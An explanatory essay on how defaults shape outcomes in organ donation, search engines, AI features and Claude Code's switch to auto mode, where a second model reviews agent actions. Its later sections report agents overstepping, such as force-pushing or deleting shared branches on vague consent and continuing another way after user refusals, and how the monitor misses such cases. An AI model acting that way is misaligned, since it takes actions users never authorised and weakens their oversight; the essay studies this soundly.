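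The law should not be blamed for all of this, because the consent rate also fell after the pandemic in Wales, which had switched to opt-out in 2015. The Welsh rate went from 63.6% in spring 2019 to 56.3% in spring 2023. A cause common to both countries is more likely, and Jansen and colleagues suggest falling trust in the National Health Service. In 2020, 70% of people polled rated the service as good, while since late 2022 more than 60% have rated it as bad. The researchers report a correlation of 0.73 between opinion of the service and family consent, but any two things that changed steadily over the same few years would correlate, so their explanation remains a guess.

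The Netherlands switched in July 2020 and went further by writing to every adult to ask for a decision. People could register a yes, register a no, or leave the decision to someone else. The state recorded anyone who didn't respond as having "No objection", so this wasn't active choice. By January 2026, 34% of adults were recorded as yes, 31% as no and 24% as having no objection, while the remaining 11% had left the decision to relatives or another person.

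Dutch family consent then seemed to jump from 48% in 2020 to 60% in 2021, partly because doctors stopped asking many of the families who would have refused. The share of potential donors who had registered a no rose from 16–20% before the change to 36–40% afterwards, and staff often had no reason to approach the relatives of those who had. Among all potential donors, including those who had said no, consent went from 33.8% in 2017–2019 to 35.8% in 2022–2025, a difference that could be due to chance. The reform gave doctors a much fuller record of what people wanted, mostly by adding more yeses and many more noes.

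### Why studies of donation disagree

Data from a single country can be misleading, especially when the law and a pandemic arrive within weeks of each other. Wales switched well before the pandemic, so its early figures avoid that overlap. *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation system in Wales* reports that 61% of potential donor cases there led to consent in the first 18 months, up from a low of 45.8%. But consent also rose in the rest of the United Kingdom, from 58.6% to 63.1%, where the law hadn't changed. A later study with 33 months of data did conclude that the Welsh law had raised consent.

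In *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) studied Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, the only 5 of 39 opt-out countries with usable records from before and after the switch. They estimated each country's trend in deceased donation and looked for a departure from it when the default changed. The odds of donation rose by 2.7% a year regardless of the law, and the switch was associated with a fall of 1.7% (the uncertainty ranges from a fall of 6.6% to a rise of 3.5%). Donation also didn't grow faster after a switch, as it might have if people had needed time to get used to the new default.

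Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, instead compared six places that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 (Slovakia, Argentina, Wales, England, the Netherlands and Scotland) with 18 countries that kept opt-in throughout. On average, switching added 1.2 deceased donors per million people each year, about 7%, though the estimate ranged from 0.7 fewer to 3.1 more. Argentina and Wales gained about five per million, and England lost about three.

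They also counted living donors, who give a kidney or part of a liver. The number of living donors fell by 4.6 per million, or 29%, which more than offset the gain in deceased donors. They attribute the drop to people hearing about an opt-out law and assuming the shortage is over. In a survey, Austrians (opt-out) were less willing than Germans (opt-in) to give an organ to a friend or a stranger, but just as willing to give one to close family.

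The health economist Stefan Felder disputes the reported fall in living donors. He argues in a comment, summarized in the University of Basel's *Does the opt-out system lead to crowding-out of living organ donations?*, that the result depends on volatile comparison countries such as Turkey and Cyprus, and on an assumption that people react to an opt-out law before it takes effect. That assumption wrongly counts pandemic years as affected by the law. Without it, the fall disappears and the rise in deceased donors becomes statistically significant.

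The country results in the original paper give Felder some support. Living donation fell in all six places, but the fall is distinguishable from chance only in England, Scotland and the Netherlands, the three that switched during the pandemic. Hospitals were postponing operations at the time, and a transplant from a living donor is easier to postpone than most. Slovakia, Argentina and Wales, which switched earlier, show falls of similar size, but these estimates are too uncertain to rule out no change. The question is open, but the default alone seems unlikely to have caused a 29% drop.

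The clearest positive result comes from comparing countries. In *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, Felder and Abbasi (2025) used data from 26 countries over 21 years. After adjusting for health spending and religion, they found that opt-out countries had 9.6 more transplants from deceased donors per million people each year. They also found fewer living donors where more organs from deceased donors were available. This is compatible with Felder's criticism, because here people respond to the actual supply of organs rather than to a mistaken belief about the law.

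| Study | Comparison | Deceased donation under opt-out, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dallacker and colleagues | Five countries, each against its own earlier trend | Odds 1.7% lower (6.6% lower to 3.5% higher) |
| Güntürkün and colleagues | Six places that switched, against 18 that kept opt-in | 1.2 more donors per million (0.7 fewer to 3.1 more) |
| Felder and Abbasi | 26 countries, mainly against one another | 9.6 more transplants per million |

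The last two rows are closer than they look, because one counts donors and the other counts transplants. A deceased donor in the United Kingdom provides about three usable organs, so 9.6 transplants come from about 3.2 donors, just above the top of Güntürkün and colleagues' range.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what else differs between the countries. Opt-out countries in Felder and Abbasi's data are more often Catholic, and every country with an English-style common-law system uses opt-in. Only the Netherlands changed its law during the period, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the default from the effect of whatever led a country to choose it. Dallacker and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing each country with its own past, but they have just five countries, and the effects of new transplant coordinators or a publicity campaign introduced with the law can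 still be mistaken for effects of the law itself. Older results vary similarly, with a 2009 review finding effects from nothing significant to six more donors per million, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Do Organ Donations Increase After the Switch to an Opt-out Default?*

The researchers also make different assumptions about families. Felder and Abbasi assume that relatives generally go along with the legal default, so their theory predicts more donation under opt-out. In England and the Netherlands, however, most relatives of people who recorded no choice refuse donation. Dallacker and colleagues cite an analysis which found that, when doctors honor families' wishes, switching to opt-out would by itself increase the number of organs recovered by 0% to 5%. Opt-out may therefore have a larger effect in countries where families rarely object, and an average across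 countries would hide this. A small rise in deceased donation is plausible, but no effect in these studies is close to the gap between 15% and 98%.

### When an agent can carry out every step

In both fields, the default determined the outcome of the step it controlled but had less and less influence on later steps. Automatic enrollment determined who was in the pension plan in month four, but much of what those employees kept depended on vesting rules and on whether their balance was mailed to them as a check. Opt-out rules determined what the donor register recorded, but a nurse still asked the family about donation.

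An AI agent can often do the later steps itself. The assistant that cancels unused subscriptions unless its user objects could work in two ways. One version can only add a subscription to a list marked "to cancel", and the user has to log in to the seller's site to cancel it. Many never will, so the default mainly changes the list. The other version logs in, cancels, confirms by email and deletes the reminder, so the same default ends the subscription.

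Defaults should therefore reach further when an agent controls the whole chain. This is an inference, since none of these researchers studied AI agents, and the size of the difference is unknown. It could add up over several steps. In an example with made-up numbers, a default starts an action for 1,000 people and three steps remain. If someone has to act at each step, and 30% of cases stop there, 343 reach the end. If an agent carries each step forward and people stop only 5% of cases at each one, 857 do.

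Part of the shrinkage in the pension studies would remain even with an agent that finishes its tasks, because it came from people without the default catching up on their own. Users whose assistant asks first may likewise get round to cancelling next month, so for an action that can wait, the gap between the two settings should narrow over time.

Whether it's good to lose the later steps depends on what happened at them. An agent that moved the $800 to the next employer's plan would have served the departing employee better, because nobody at that step was using judgment worth keeping. But a family at a hospital bedside may know that the patient changed their mind last year and never told the register. Similarly, the sister who shares the subscription knows about the photographs, and an assistant that goes straight from decision to cancellation leaves no point at which anyone would ask her.

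## Software settings left as they came

The company that chooses a software default usually earns money when users leave the setting alone, whereas an employer that automatically enrolls its staff in a pension plan often has to pay more in matching contributions. Google has paid Apple a share of its search-advertising revenue since 2005, and in return Apple makes Google the default search engine in Safari. By 2021, Google was paying browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion a year for such deals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). That was almost four times as much as all its other search costs combined.

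Nearly 90% of American searches go to Google. That could be because most people prefer it or because most people never change their default search engine. To find out which, someone has to change the default and observe what people do.

### Paying people to try Bing

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, first published in 2025. In spring 2024, the researchers recruited American desktop users from an online survey panel. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used from two weeks before the experiment until two months after it began. The final analysis covers 1,461 people, 96% of whom mostly used Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups.

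| Group | People | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active Choice | 149 | Asked which search engine they wanted as their default, and guided them through setting it | 2.5% |
| Default Change | 136 | Offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone | About 40% |
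| Switch Bonus | 1,059 | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | 22% |

The 22% leaves out members of the last group who saw altered versions of Bing's pages, which were part of a separate test.

When researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine and showed them where to click, only 1.2% switched to Bing, so neither inattention nor effort can explain why the rest stayed with Google. Among people who started with Bing, 14% switched to Google, though that group had only 32 people. If this pattern holds more widely, making everyone choose could increase Google's share.

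Most of Google's users had little experience of Bing, so this evidence alone does not show that they simply prefer Google. When Allcott and colleagues offered participants $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those kept Bing when asked to choose again with no money at stake. Their ratings of Bing also improved, closing about a third of the original gap with Google. In an exit survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

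If people can get used to Bing in two weeks, their earlier preference for Google may also have come partly from habit. A preference formed under a default isn't fully independent of that default, even if people confirm it when asked.

The different payments give some idea of how strong these preferences were. During the two weeks, Bing's share of searches was 31% among people offered $1, 64% among those offered $10 and 74% among those offered $25. Many people cared little which search engine they used, while some wouldn't give up Google even for $25.

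### Inertia and preference

The Default Change group had to remember to switch back to Google by themselves. Of them, 81% took the $10. Bing still had 66% of their searches after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. In the exit survey, 42% of those still using Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing. Inertia and preference seem to have mattered about equally, as far as people can report their own reasons.

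Comparing this group with the Switch Bonus group provides a check that doesn't depend on self-reports. Bing's final share of searches was about 40% when participants weren't asked to choose again and 22% when they were. Part of that gap exists because more people agreed to try Bing for two days than for two weeks. Among those who took the money, the shares were 46% and 35%. But people who would accept two days of Bing and refuse two weeks probably like Google more than most, so the 11-point gap may understate the inertia.

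Allcott and colleagues also built a model of these choices. In it, the share of people who use a search engine other than their default is

s = (1 − φ) × S(d − σ(1 − δ))

Here φ is the share of users who never pay attention to the setting, and d is how much better people believe the other search engine to be, negative if they think it is worse. The symbol σ is the one-time effort of switching, and δ is the weight people give to the next two weeks compared with the current two, so σ(1 − δ) spreads the effort over all the time they will use the new search engine. S converts the result into the share of attentive users who would switch, given how much tastes vary.

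They estimate that φ is 34% and that σ is close to zero, compared with $250 in Choukhmane's pension model. A browser setting is easier to change than a pension, but the two models may also describe some of the same behavior in different terms, since people leave a setting alone both when they never look at it and when they find changing it too much trouble.

The formula shows why active choice can do so little when changing the default does so much. Suppose that 10% of attentive users would choose Bing whichever search engine came first. If Google is the default, Bing gets 10% of the attentive 66%, which is 6.6% of all users. If everyone has to choose, it gets 10%. If Bing is the default, it gets the same 6.6% plus the 34% who never pay attention, or 40.6% altogether. (The 10% is made up, and the example ignores what people learn by using Bing.)

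In the researchers' simulations, showing a choice screen when people install Google's Chrome browser adds 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default in every browser adds 39 points but leaves the average user $73 a year worse off, because many people end up with a search engine they like much less. A third policy starts everyone on Bing and requires them to choose later. This takes 15 points from Google and leaves users about as well off as before, because they choose after trying both.

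Users also put up with worse results. The extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page for some participants. Their ratings of Bing clearly fell, but its share of searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance. The researchers can't rule out a drop of up to 9 points. Still, a company whose product is the default may be able to let quality slip without losing many users.

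The experiment covered only desktop computers, and changing a default may take more effort on a phone. The participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and people who take surveys for money may respond more readily to a $10 offer. The researchers have ties to both Microsoft and Google. Three of the five used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, has done litigation consulting for Google. Microsoft's Bing division also shared data with the researchers.

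### The court case over paid defaults

In 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying for default placement. His final judgment of December 5, 2025 lets Google keep paying, but bars the terms that made the deals exclusive. Apple and other partners must be free to change the default every year, and to set a different one for uses such as private browsing. The one-year limit on default contracts also covers AI apps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025).

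The Justice Department had asked for a ban on the payments. Judge Mehta accepted that a ban could stimulate competition, and that without one, Google's partners would have a reason to stay with Google because it can pay more. But he refused to impose one because it might hurt the companies that receive the money and have knock-on effects in other markets. He also thought AI companies were better placed to bid against Google than existing search engines had been, and was prepared to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

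For someone who never opens the settings page, the yearly limit makes no difference unless Apple or Samsung picks another search engine. These companies will probably consider what their customers like, but they will also consider who pays the most. More search companies can now compete to be the default, but the device maker still chooses it for passive users.

Mehta also ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals, reasoning that Google's default deals had deprived them of the data they needed to improve. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that this will help much. Using Bing's internal records, Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click from 23.5% to 24.8%, with little effect on market share. They call this the most speculative part of their work. The U.S. Department of Justice points to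 Mehta's finding that being the default on Microsoft's Edge browser gave Bing enough searches to make its desktop results nearly as good as Google's.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The Justice Department replies that Google has never persuasively explained why it would spend $26 billion a year on defaults that rivals had no chance of winning.

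The experiment partly supports each side. Most people choose Google when asked, which fits Google's argument. But many of them would choose differently after using Bing for two weeks, and the default deals make them less likely to ever try it.

The Justice Department and the states that sued alongside it still want the payments banned. The states argue that without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the Justice Department filed its brief on October 21, 2026. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for an argument date as early as December 9.

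### AI features that arrive switched on

A browser needs a default search engine because it must send searches somewhere. An AI feature in an existing app could stay off until the user turns it on, but many companies enable it by default.

*Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) presents 90 examples of how companies promote AI features in 53 apps and websites that previously worked without generative AI. The researchers gathered the examples over four months, starting in September 2024, from their own screens, people they knew and open calls on social media. The collection isn't representative, so it can't show how common any practice is. The researchers also hold that pushing people to use AI harms the environment. But their examples show what some companies gave users who did nothing, and how those users could opt out at the time.

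| Product | What a user who does nothing gets | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Strava, an exercise tracker | AI comments on their workouts | No way to turn them off at launch |
| YouTube | Automatically dubbed videos | Turn dubbing off separately for each video |
| Notion, a note-taking and database app | An "AI summary" field in every new database | Choose "ignore", because the usual delete command isn't offered |
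| X, the social network | X uses their data to train AI models | Find and change a setting that is five steps away |

When users can refuse, their refusal may be only temporary. Beignon and colleagues found that apps often offer only "maybe later" or a similar phrase, and that Google Play let users turn off one AI feature only temporarily. This favors the company if only acceptance is permanent. Suppose an app asks once a month and a user has a 10% chance of accepting each time, perhaps by tapping the wrong button. After ten months, there is a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance that they have accepted, even though they were inclined to refuse every time.

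Companies have reason to want high usage, which makes them look innovative and can help justify a higher price. In January 2025, Microsoft announced price increases of 43% for personal subscriptions to its Microsoft 365 office software and 30% for family ones. Beignon and colleagues describe AI features as an excuse for increases like these, though they don't claim that designers set out to harm anyone.

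Usage figures for a feature that is on by default are weak evidence of whether people want it. Bing had about 40% of searches in the Default Change group at the end, and a company that saw only that number might have concluded that it had won over two-fifths of its users. The researchers learned otherwise by asking people why they had stayed and by giving another group a fresh choice. A company that wanted to know whether its users liked automatic dubbing could do the same after a few weeks.

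Companies have a reasonable case for switching some features on by default. Many people who tried Bing found it better than they had expected, and few of them would have tried it without a push. Someone who has never heard a dubbed video may not know they would like one. The case is strongest when the feature is easy to notice and turn off, and when the company asks users again after they have tried it. Strava's comments were easy to notice, but users who disliked them couldn't turn them off.

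The argument doesn't work for training data. A person who uses Bing for two weeks learns what its results are like, but someone whose posts X uses for training sees no difference in the app and so has nothing to judge. Beignon and colleagues found that apps that let users refuse this use of their data didn't tell them about the option and often buried it among other settings. A user who has left such a setting on for a year may be happy with it or may never have known it existed. Turning it off also undoes less than switching back to Google does, because it doesn't remove the posts from a model already trained on them.

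## Permission prompts and the move to acting without them

A coding agent's default permission setting determines how it handles every command it tries to run, which can mean hundreds in a day. Until August 14, 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user had told it not to. Anthropic changed that default, and new sessions for most subscribers now start in auto mode, in which a second AI model checks most consequential actions and allows or blocks them, usually without showing the user a prompt.

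Anthropic defended the change with an unusual amount of data on how people answer permission prompts. Most of the data concerns whether prompts prevent harm, but it is also relevant to how much a user decides by clicking "approve".

### How auto mode works

Auto mode was opt-in at first. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on March 24 as a preview for Team customers, and developers had to start the program with a special option before they could select the mode. It became available to all users on July 10 and the default five weeks later.

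According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode generally applies the user's own rules first, such as one that forbids a certain command. The agent can then read files and edit most of those in the project folder without further checks. Nearly everything else goes to the second model, which by default blocks actions such as releasing software to the public, deleting cloud storage in bulk, or "force-pushing", which overwrites the shared history of a project's code. When the model blocks something, the agent gets a reason and looks for another way to do the job. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, permission prompts come back.

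The check also depends on what the user has typed. If the user writes "don't push", it blocks pushes until the user withdraws the instruction, though the instruction can get lost if the program shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Permission has to be more specific than prohibition. To clear a block on a force-push, the user has to name the branch (the line of work) that the agent would overwrite, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. The approval normally covers only one action.

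The user can interrupt at any time but, as with Mistral AI's stop button, has no set period to veto an action before it starts, because the action runs as soon as the check allows it.

### Who was switched

What happened to passive users depended on their plan and on whether anyone had already chosen a mode.

| Situation | Starting mode if the user does nothing |
|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra or Team plan, no mode set | Auto, from August 14 |
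| User had set a different mode | The user's own mode, though Claude Code may ask once about switching |
| Team administrator had set a mode | The administrator's mode |
| Enterprise plan, or access through the API or a cloud provider, no mode set | Manual at first, then auto from late September |
| Organization set up for HIPAA, the American health privacy law | Manual |

Anthropic announced the change on August 7, a week ahead, and mentioned it in its weekly digest for Claude Code users. People who read neither found out when their first session started in auto mode. In a terminal, the text window where many programmers work, a notice appeared once at the top of the session. In the code editor VS Code, the notice stayed on screen until the user dismissed it. A single keyboard shortcut switches back to manual mode for one session, and the screen always shows the current mode. Making manual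 mode permanent requires changing a settings file, which programmers can do easily but may put off.

Anthropic gave business customers longer. In August, it kept auto mode opt-in for Enterprise and API customers so that their administrators could review it, and said it planned to make it the default within about a month. The change reached customers of outside cloud providers on September 25 and all remaining plans on September 28, according to Anthropic's release notes. Administrators can still set another default or turn auto mode off for the whole organization.

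On October 22, Anthropic said it would extend the new default beyond programming. Auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and Enterprise administrators would get an email before it reached their organizations. Anthropic's published safety data on auto mode come only from Claude Code. Work with email or documents may be harder to check and undo than code.

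### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March, the company reported 93%. Repeated prompts can wear people down until they approve without really looking, which researchers call approval fatigue. The 97% rate looks like a symptom.

The approval rate doesn't prove inattention, though, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the agent's commands if 2% were bad. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. But it also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, and this comparison makes fatigue more plausible.

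Plans and commands differ in ways that affect this comparison. A user rejects a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and typing what to change, so many of these rejections are probably edits. A plan also comes in ordinary language before any work has started, while a permission prompt may show a line of code in the middle of a job, when refusing stops the work. The 36-percentage-point gap can't measure how many users have stopped reading prompts, but it does show that users often reject or revise what they're shown when it is readable and offers a real choice.

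### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being studied. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave these commands to the automated check.

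The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, adding human testers to the software check would have made almost no difference to safety. Together they stopped 943 commands, six more than the check stopped alone. Testers refused 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

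In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The high catch rate therefore probably doesn't come from blocking actions indiscriminately.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it could have another cause. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized. Even early in a session, the refusal rate was low.

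The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers, because the files weren't theirs and they could sensibly assume that nothing in a test environment mattered. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. People protecting their own work might well refuse more than 13.6%, but they would have to refuse more than six times as many as the testers did to match the check.

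The independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the check works better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data for analysis. A model rated how much harm each action did and how clearly the user had asked for it. At a severity of 7 or more out of 10, roughly the level of deleting rows from a company's live database, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The rate in auto mode was 2.4%, and it was also lower at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

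This comparison is much weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Auto mode was still opt-in, and Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Users who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work in manual mode, and mistakes in risky work cause more damage whoever approves them.

The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, with serious unrequested harm in 12 of them. If the systems flagged those 12 in each mode, along with 178 harmless manual sessions and 488 harmless auto ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto, even though both modes were equally safe. These counts are made up, and nothing suggests that this happened. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the rates among all sessions.

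The same problem affects its productivity figure. Among Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted auto mode, people who used it proposed about 25% more code changes, but keen users may both adopt new features early and submit more code.

Anthropic designed the product, ran or commissioned these studies, and benefits if people leave its agents running for longer. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the company published several that are unfavorable to its product. But the experiment is the only one of these comparisons that gave people and the check the same commands, and an outside group could repeat it fairly cheaply.

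### When the danger depends on what the user meant

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a reviewer could spot them without knowing much about the project. Many agent mistakes are harder to judge because the action would be fine if the user had wanted it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning the copies on their own computer, and the agent might delete the shared ones.

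Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports a test on 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped, all from Anthropic employees' sessions. The check missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the check and the model behind it, so the current rate may be lower.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the check treated this as permission to force-push. It could also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar action later. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

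A user who reads the prompt has an advantage here because they know what they meant by "clean up". Some of the 52 actions were in the collection because an employee had refused them. Anthropic called the miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves each action. It said the check couldn't simply replace careful human review on high-stakes systems, and gave much the same advice when it changed the default in August.

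Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that human input is indispensable for this reason. If the user never said which branches they meant, a better model can't recover the answer from the request. They also cite industry practice, having found in April 2026 that 15 of 21 agent systems asked for approval while running and that none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Claude Code's new default comes close to relying on a model alone for many actions, which weakens this second argument. The argument about missing information still holds, but it favors prompts only if people read them, and the paper describes users turning into "OK-button machines".

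### What users did before the change

Many users had already loosened the old default, so it applied to fewer people than the word "default" suggests. By June 2026, 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, or had used a mode that skips nearly all prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. About half of users had written standing permissions for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed almost any command.

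The broadest of these rules don't apply in auto mode. The August change may therefore have added oversight for users who had written such a rule and never chosen a starting mode, because commands that used to run unseen now go through the check, but it removed oversight for users who had been reading every prompt.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that more experienced users are more likely to let Claude Code act without asking for approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops, and users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

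Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The figures fit this conclusion, but they also fit other explanations. Users who approve each step have less need to interrupt because they can decline a step instead. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which go wrong more often. And the people who reached 750 sessions within a few months liked the tool enough to keep using it, so the figures may partly reflect which users stayed rather than how users changed.

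Most interruptions also aren't refusals. Users interrupted most often, 32% of the time, to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. So the 9% is a poor estimate of how often watchful users stop something harmful.

It is also hard to keep watching an agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and much of an agent's appeal is that they don't have to.

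The agent also provided a safeguard by stopping to ask questions. It did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Auto mode partly weakens this safeguard by encouraging the agent to continue without stopping for clarification unless the user's request calls for it. This is awkward when combined with a check that tends to read too much into vague requests, because the agent would find out what the user meant by asking.

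In February, Anthropic also argued that rules requiring humans to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The later experiment supports that argument better than the usage data did, at least for long runs of similar prompts.

### Fatigue and deadlines

Usage records show what people clicked but not why, so researchers have to ask them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

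One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. A third described skipping review altogether with three hours left to deliver. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and time pressure, and that tools shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. A tool that learns what to allow from a user's clicks could stop asking about an action because the user approved it a few times in a rush.

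People's attention drops more for some requests than for others. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This suggests that rare prompts about serious actions would get better answers than constant prompts about everything. But these are self-reports from volunteers, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command that should have stood out among the ordinary ones.

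Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules stopped fewer overreaching actions than either of the other methods. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. This is evidence from outside Anthropic that supports the company's doubts about prompts. It also suggests that having users write rules in advance doesn't help much if they use the rules to postpone decisions.

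Even a rested user can read every word of some prompts without learning what will happen if they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't include enough information for the user to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Because people post about disasters rather than uneventful days, the reports can't be used to estimate how often approval goes wrong.

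### What a click on "approve" is worth

By a rough estimate from the published figures, a command that a user has approved is only slightly less likely to be dangerous than one nobody has reviewed. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 permission prompts concern a dangerous command, a rate assumed only for this example. If users behave like Anthropic's testers, they approve about 86 of those 100. If they also approve 97% of the other 9,900, or about 9,603, dangerous commands make up 0.9% of everything approved, compared with 1% of all prompts.

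A refusal is more informative than an approval. On the same assumptions, users refuse about 14 dangerous commands and 297 ordinary ones, so about 4.4% of refused commands are dangerous, over four times the starting rate. The calculation mixes paid testers with real users, so the exact values mean little, but the difference between approved and refused commands is large enough to take seriously. People approve commands to keep working, so a refusal suggests that something made them stop.

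Even a refusal can be hard to interpret. One of the practitioners turned down several of the agent's requests while fixing a bug, and the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected their refusals. They may have meant to rule out the whole original approach, while the agent took each refusal to apply to only one command.

An approval is better evidence of a decision when prompts are rare and the user can see what the action will do. Approving a plan after asking for two changes is fairly good evidence, since the requests show that the user read the plan. When a user gives their sixtieth approval of the afternoon, for a command they couldn't have understood, it shows little more than that someone was at the keyboard and could have refused. How far the chance to refuse makes them responsible for the result is a separate moral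 and legal question.

Auto mode removes most of these clicks, so the user no longer appears to have decided each action. The user's only remaining decisions are the original request and the choice of mode, if they made one. A programmer who switched to auto mode in July had at least chosen to let a model do the reviewing. One who missed the notice in August had not, and what an agent may infer from that silence is a separate problem. On the evidence so far, the second programmer is probably better protected from an obviously dangerous command than a colleague answering their sixtieth prompt, even though the second programmer never agreed to auto mode.

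## When the agent's preference becomes the user's decision

A user who lets a coding agent run commands without asking for approval may still expect to make the larger decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and offers advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. But an agent can set a default for these decisions too, even without a mode or setting for it. It proceeds with the option it favors, and that option stands unless the user objects.

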